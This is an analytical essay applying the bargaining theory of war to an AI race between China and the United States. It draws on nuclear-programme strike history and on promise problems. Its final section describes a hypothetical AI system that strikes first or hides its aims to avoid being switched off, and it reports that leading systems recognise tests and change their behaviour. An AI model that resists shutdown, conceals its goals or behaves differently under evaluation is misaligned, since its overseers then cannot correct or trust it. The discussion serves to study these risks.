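Foreign governments can see a large data centre but cannot tell from outside what its systems can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two rival governments could each think they were ahead, and one might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers. Both could then expect to win, which is one of Fearon's reasons why states fail to reach a peaceful bargain.

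Some contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues see the greatest danger in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, while others see it in the race to build AGI. If ambiguity is the main danger, getting through that period quickly might make war less likely, but a faster race would leave rivals less time to correct their mistakes.

The speed of a shift in power also matters, because states can offset a slow shift with gradual concessions but may not be able to offset a sudden one. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine automated research that fits ten years of AI progress into one.

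Expert forecasts give this possibility some support, although they are guesses about something that has never happened. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who saw a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of those asked gave at least even odds that technology would then advance over ten times faster within five years.

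A feedback loop in AI research is self-sustaining if each improvement speeds up research enough to bring on the next at least as quickly, without ever more chips and researchers. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a loop may have begun, because AI systems now do so much of the programming in AI development. Cunningham and others, writing in September 2026, find that the loops are not yet self-sustaining. If they are right, rivals still have time to respond by means other than war, though a loop could become self-sustaining before foreign governments noticed.

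To attack, leaders would also have to believe that a technical lead would bring domination. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see more evidence, which makes preventive war less likely for now. The researchers also doubt that China is racing to build it. American policy has been inconsistent. The government has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which makes little sense if it expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the others.

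American statements could still persuade foreign governments that the threat is real. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 about using military superiority to achieve an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the lead the United States held after the Soviet collapse. A foreign government may read this as national policy. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power, although a private company had built it.

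### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The nearest historical evidence comes from states that tried to stop a rival from building nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when countries targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks were part of wars already under way. Examples include the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in Norway in the Second World War and Iraq's bombing of an Iranian nuclear power plant in the 1980s.

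Only a handful of attacks on nuclear programmes happened outside a war. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The United States attacked an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993 and bombed Iraq again with Britain in 1998. Fuhrmann's count predates the American air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, so it is now too low.

Governments considered attacking rivals' nuclear programmes more often than they did so. President Kennedy weighed using force against China's programme in the early 1960s, and his officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. In 1967, Egypt planned to destroy Israel's main nuclear site.

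Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do either when they had fought the other country before, when it was highly autocratic, or when their foreign policies diverged. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of earlier fighting, but they did not test whether it held under other assumptions.

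A preventive attack on an AI project looks more likely if fear of retaliation does not deter states. However, the statistics are better evidence about why states consider attacking than about why they attack, because the dataset combines attacks with plans that governments abandoned, and retaliation is a reason to abandon a plan. The dataset counts Kennedy's government as having seriously considered an attack, although it held back partly because the consequences would have been too severe. Fuhrmann gives the same explanation for American restraint towards North Korea in 1994.

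The record also contains very few attacks on states that already had nuclear weapons. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, but neither country went ahead. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's main nuclear site during the 1991 Gulf War and missed. China and the United States, the leading AI powers, can both retaliate with nuclear weapons.

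AI projects would also be harder to stop. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main site, so Israel could set each programme back with a single raid. An AI power has many data centres and trained researchers, and software that it can copy. Every non-nuclear country whose nuclear programme was attacked was undemocratic, so these cases are weak evidence about whether China would attack the United States, a democracy with nuclear weapons.

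### Attacking a nuclear power over AI

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash conclude that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They think a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI would no longer have to guess what AGI could do, and might use it to attack with smaller losses. But the United States did not go to war to preserve its monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949.

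Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they doubt that cyberattacks could stop the rival. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than let Soviet missiles stay in Cuba. They think a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

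An attacker might also expect to keep the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman argue that because both sides would want to avoid nuclear war, a state might judge that it could attack with cyber operations or conventional weapons without provoking a full nuclear response. This is plausible, but it depends on the other side recognising that the attack is limited, perhaps while its computers are failing.

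A war seems more likely to start over Taiwan than at a data centre in Nevada. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. The dispute over the island long predates modern AI, so AI would be an additional reason to fight. It would matter most if one side thought it would lose access to the chips by waiting.

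On this evidence, an open attack on a nuclear power's AI project is unlikely while the project's military value remains uncertain. Covert interference is considerably more likely, because it takes few resources and a government can deny it. An AI race could also make a crisis that began over something else more dangerous.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States become more resilient and better able to counter hostile uses of AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience could also reduce a state's own reasons to attack. In the table's last row, if the state expected to lose 60 units under a dominant rival instead of 100, open strikes would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain to dominate.

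### Why promises weaken as power grows

The leading state could also try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest find two problems with how the United States could credibly promise not to trample other countries. Both arise because the promise has to hold after US power has grown.

They call the first the power shift problem. Today the United States might lose more from a damaged reputation than it would gain by bullying a rival. If AI gave it a decisive advantage, the gain would be far larger, and other states would be less able to punish it. Similarly, a deposit that seems enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied.

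The type shift problem is that a rival could trust the current American president and still fear a successor, because new leaders may have different aims. If each new president had a 10 per cent chance of being willing to trample a rival, the chance that at least one of the next five would be is 41 per cent. Power may also change the person who holds it.

Governments often show good faith by making sacrifices up front, but that does not work well here. An aggressive state would sacrifice at least as much as a restrained one to avoid a preventive war, because it would also get to dominate its rivals later. Rivals therefore cannot tell the two apart by their willingness to make sacrifices.

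A better measure would make the later betrayal impossible, or harmful to the country that committed it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, so that the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But a country with a decisive advantage might be able to take the chips back. The United States could also build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, but developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to check that no secret system lacked the restriction, and that the restricted systems would not help build an unrestricted successor.

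Congress could make promises somewhat stronger by tightening its control over the use of force. But the Trump administration maintained that it did not need congressional approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran. A rival could reasonably doubt that the law would restrain a president who expected a quick and almost bloodless victory.

These difficulties are greatest when everyone is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest argue that in practice modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. If a rival sees a 60 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States will get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that it will then trample others, the overall danger is about 34 per cent. If the rival would attack only when the danger exceeded 30 per cent, lowering the last figure to 70 per cent would prevent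 the attack by reducing the danger to about 29 per cent. This is the most persuasive part of their case, though a small misstep, such as a boastful speech, could raise the danger by just as much.

Patell and Guest think diplomacy cannot solve the commitment problem by itself, because assurances are easy to give, but regular contact can show whether a government's aims are changing. A channel for reporting AI incidents could also help a government learn, before it retaliated, that a failure was an accident or the work of criminals. Such a channel would do less to reassure a government that feared what its rival would do with a lasting lead.

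### War between people and AI systems

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to conflict between people and AI systems in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026). Suppose an AI system has goals that conflict with those of the people who run it. They can switch it off today but may not be able to once it is more capable. They would have no way to enforce a promise from the AI to leave them alone then, and a later government or a frightened company might break their own promise not to switch it off. Rendall and colleagues describe the danger that each side might have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

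The argument requires only that the system pursue a goal it could not achieve if switched off, even if the system is neither conscious nor hostile. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043.

One reply is that the goals might not conflict. Some philosophers expect a superintelligence to adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Rendall and colleagues answer that philosophers dispute whether intelligence leads to moral insight, and that a system might recognise what is right without acting on it. Careful training could also prevent a conflict, but current methods reward a system's behaviour and leave its reasons largely unknown.

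Another reply is that a war requires two sides that can fight. A weak system would lose, and a superintelligence might win so easily that it had no need to bargain. The commitment problem would then arise only between these two stages, a period that might be short if AI improves quickly. Even then, a capable system might do better to hide its aims and wait than to attack. This makes a sudden war less likely, but people would lose their chance to act in time. Rendall and colleagues report that leading systems can often recognise tests and sometimes change their behaviour.

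The comparison with states is also imperfect because people build AI systems. Developers can study a system before they release it and decide not to build a stronger one yet, whereas no government can examine a rival's leaders from the inside or choose how quickly a rival grows. Goldstein's proposals include better ways to measure what AI systems can do and a cap on how fast they improve. The cap would slow the shift in power, but competing companies and governments would all have to accept it, so they would first have to solve the commitment problem among themselves.
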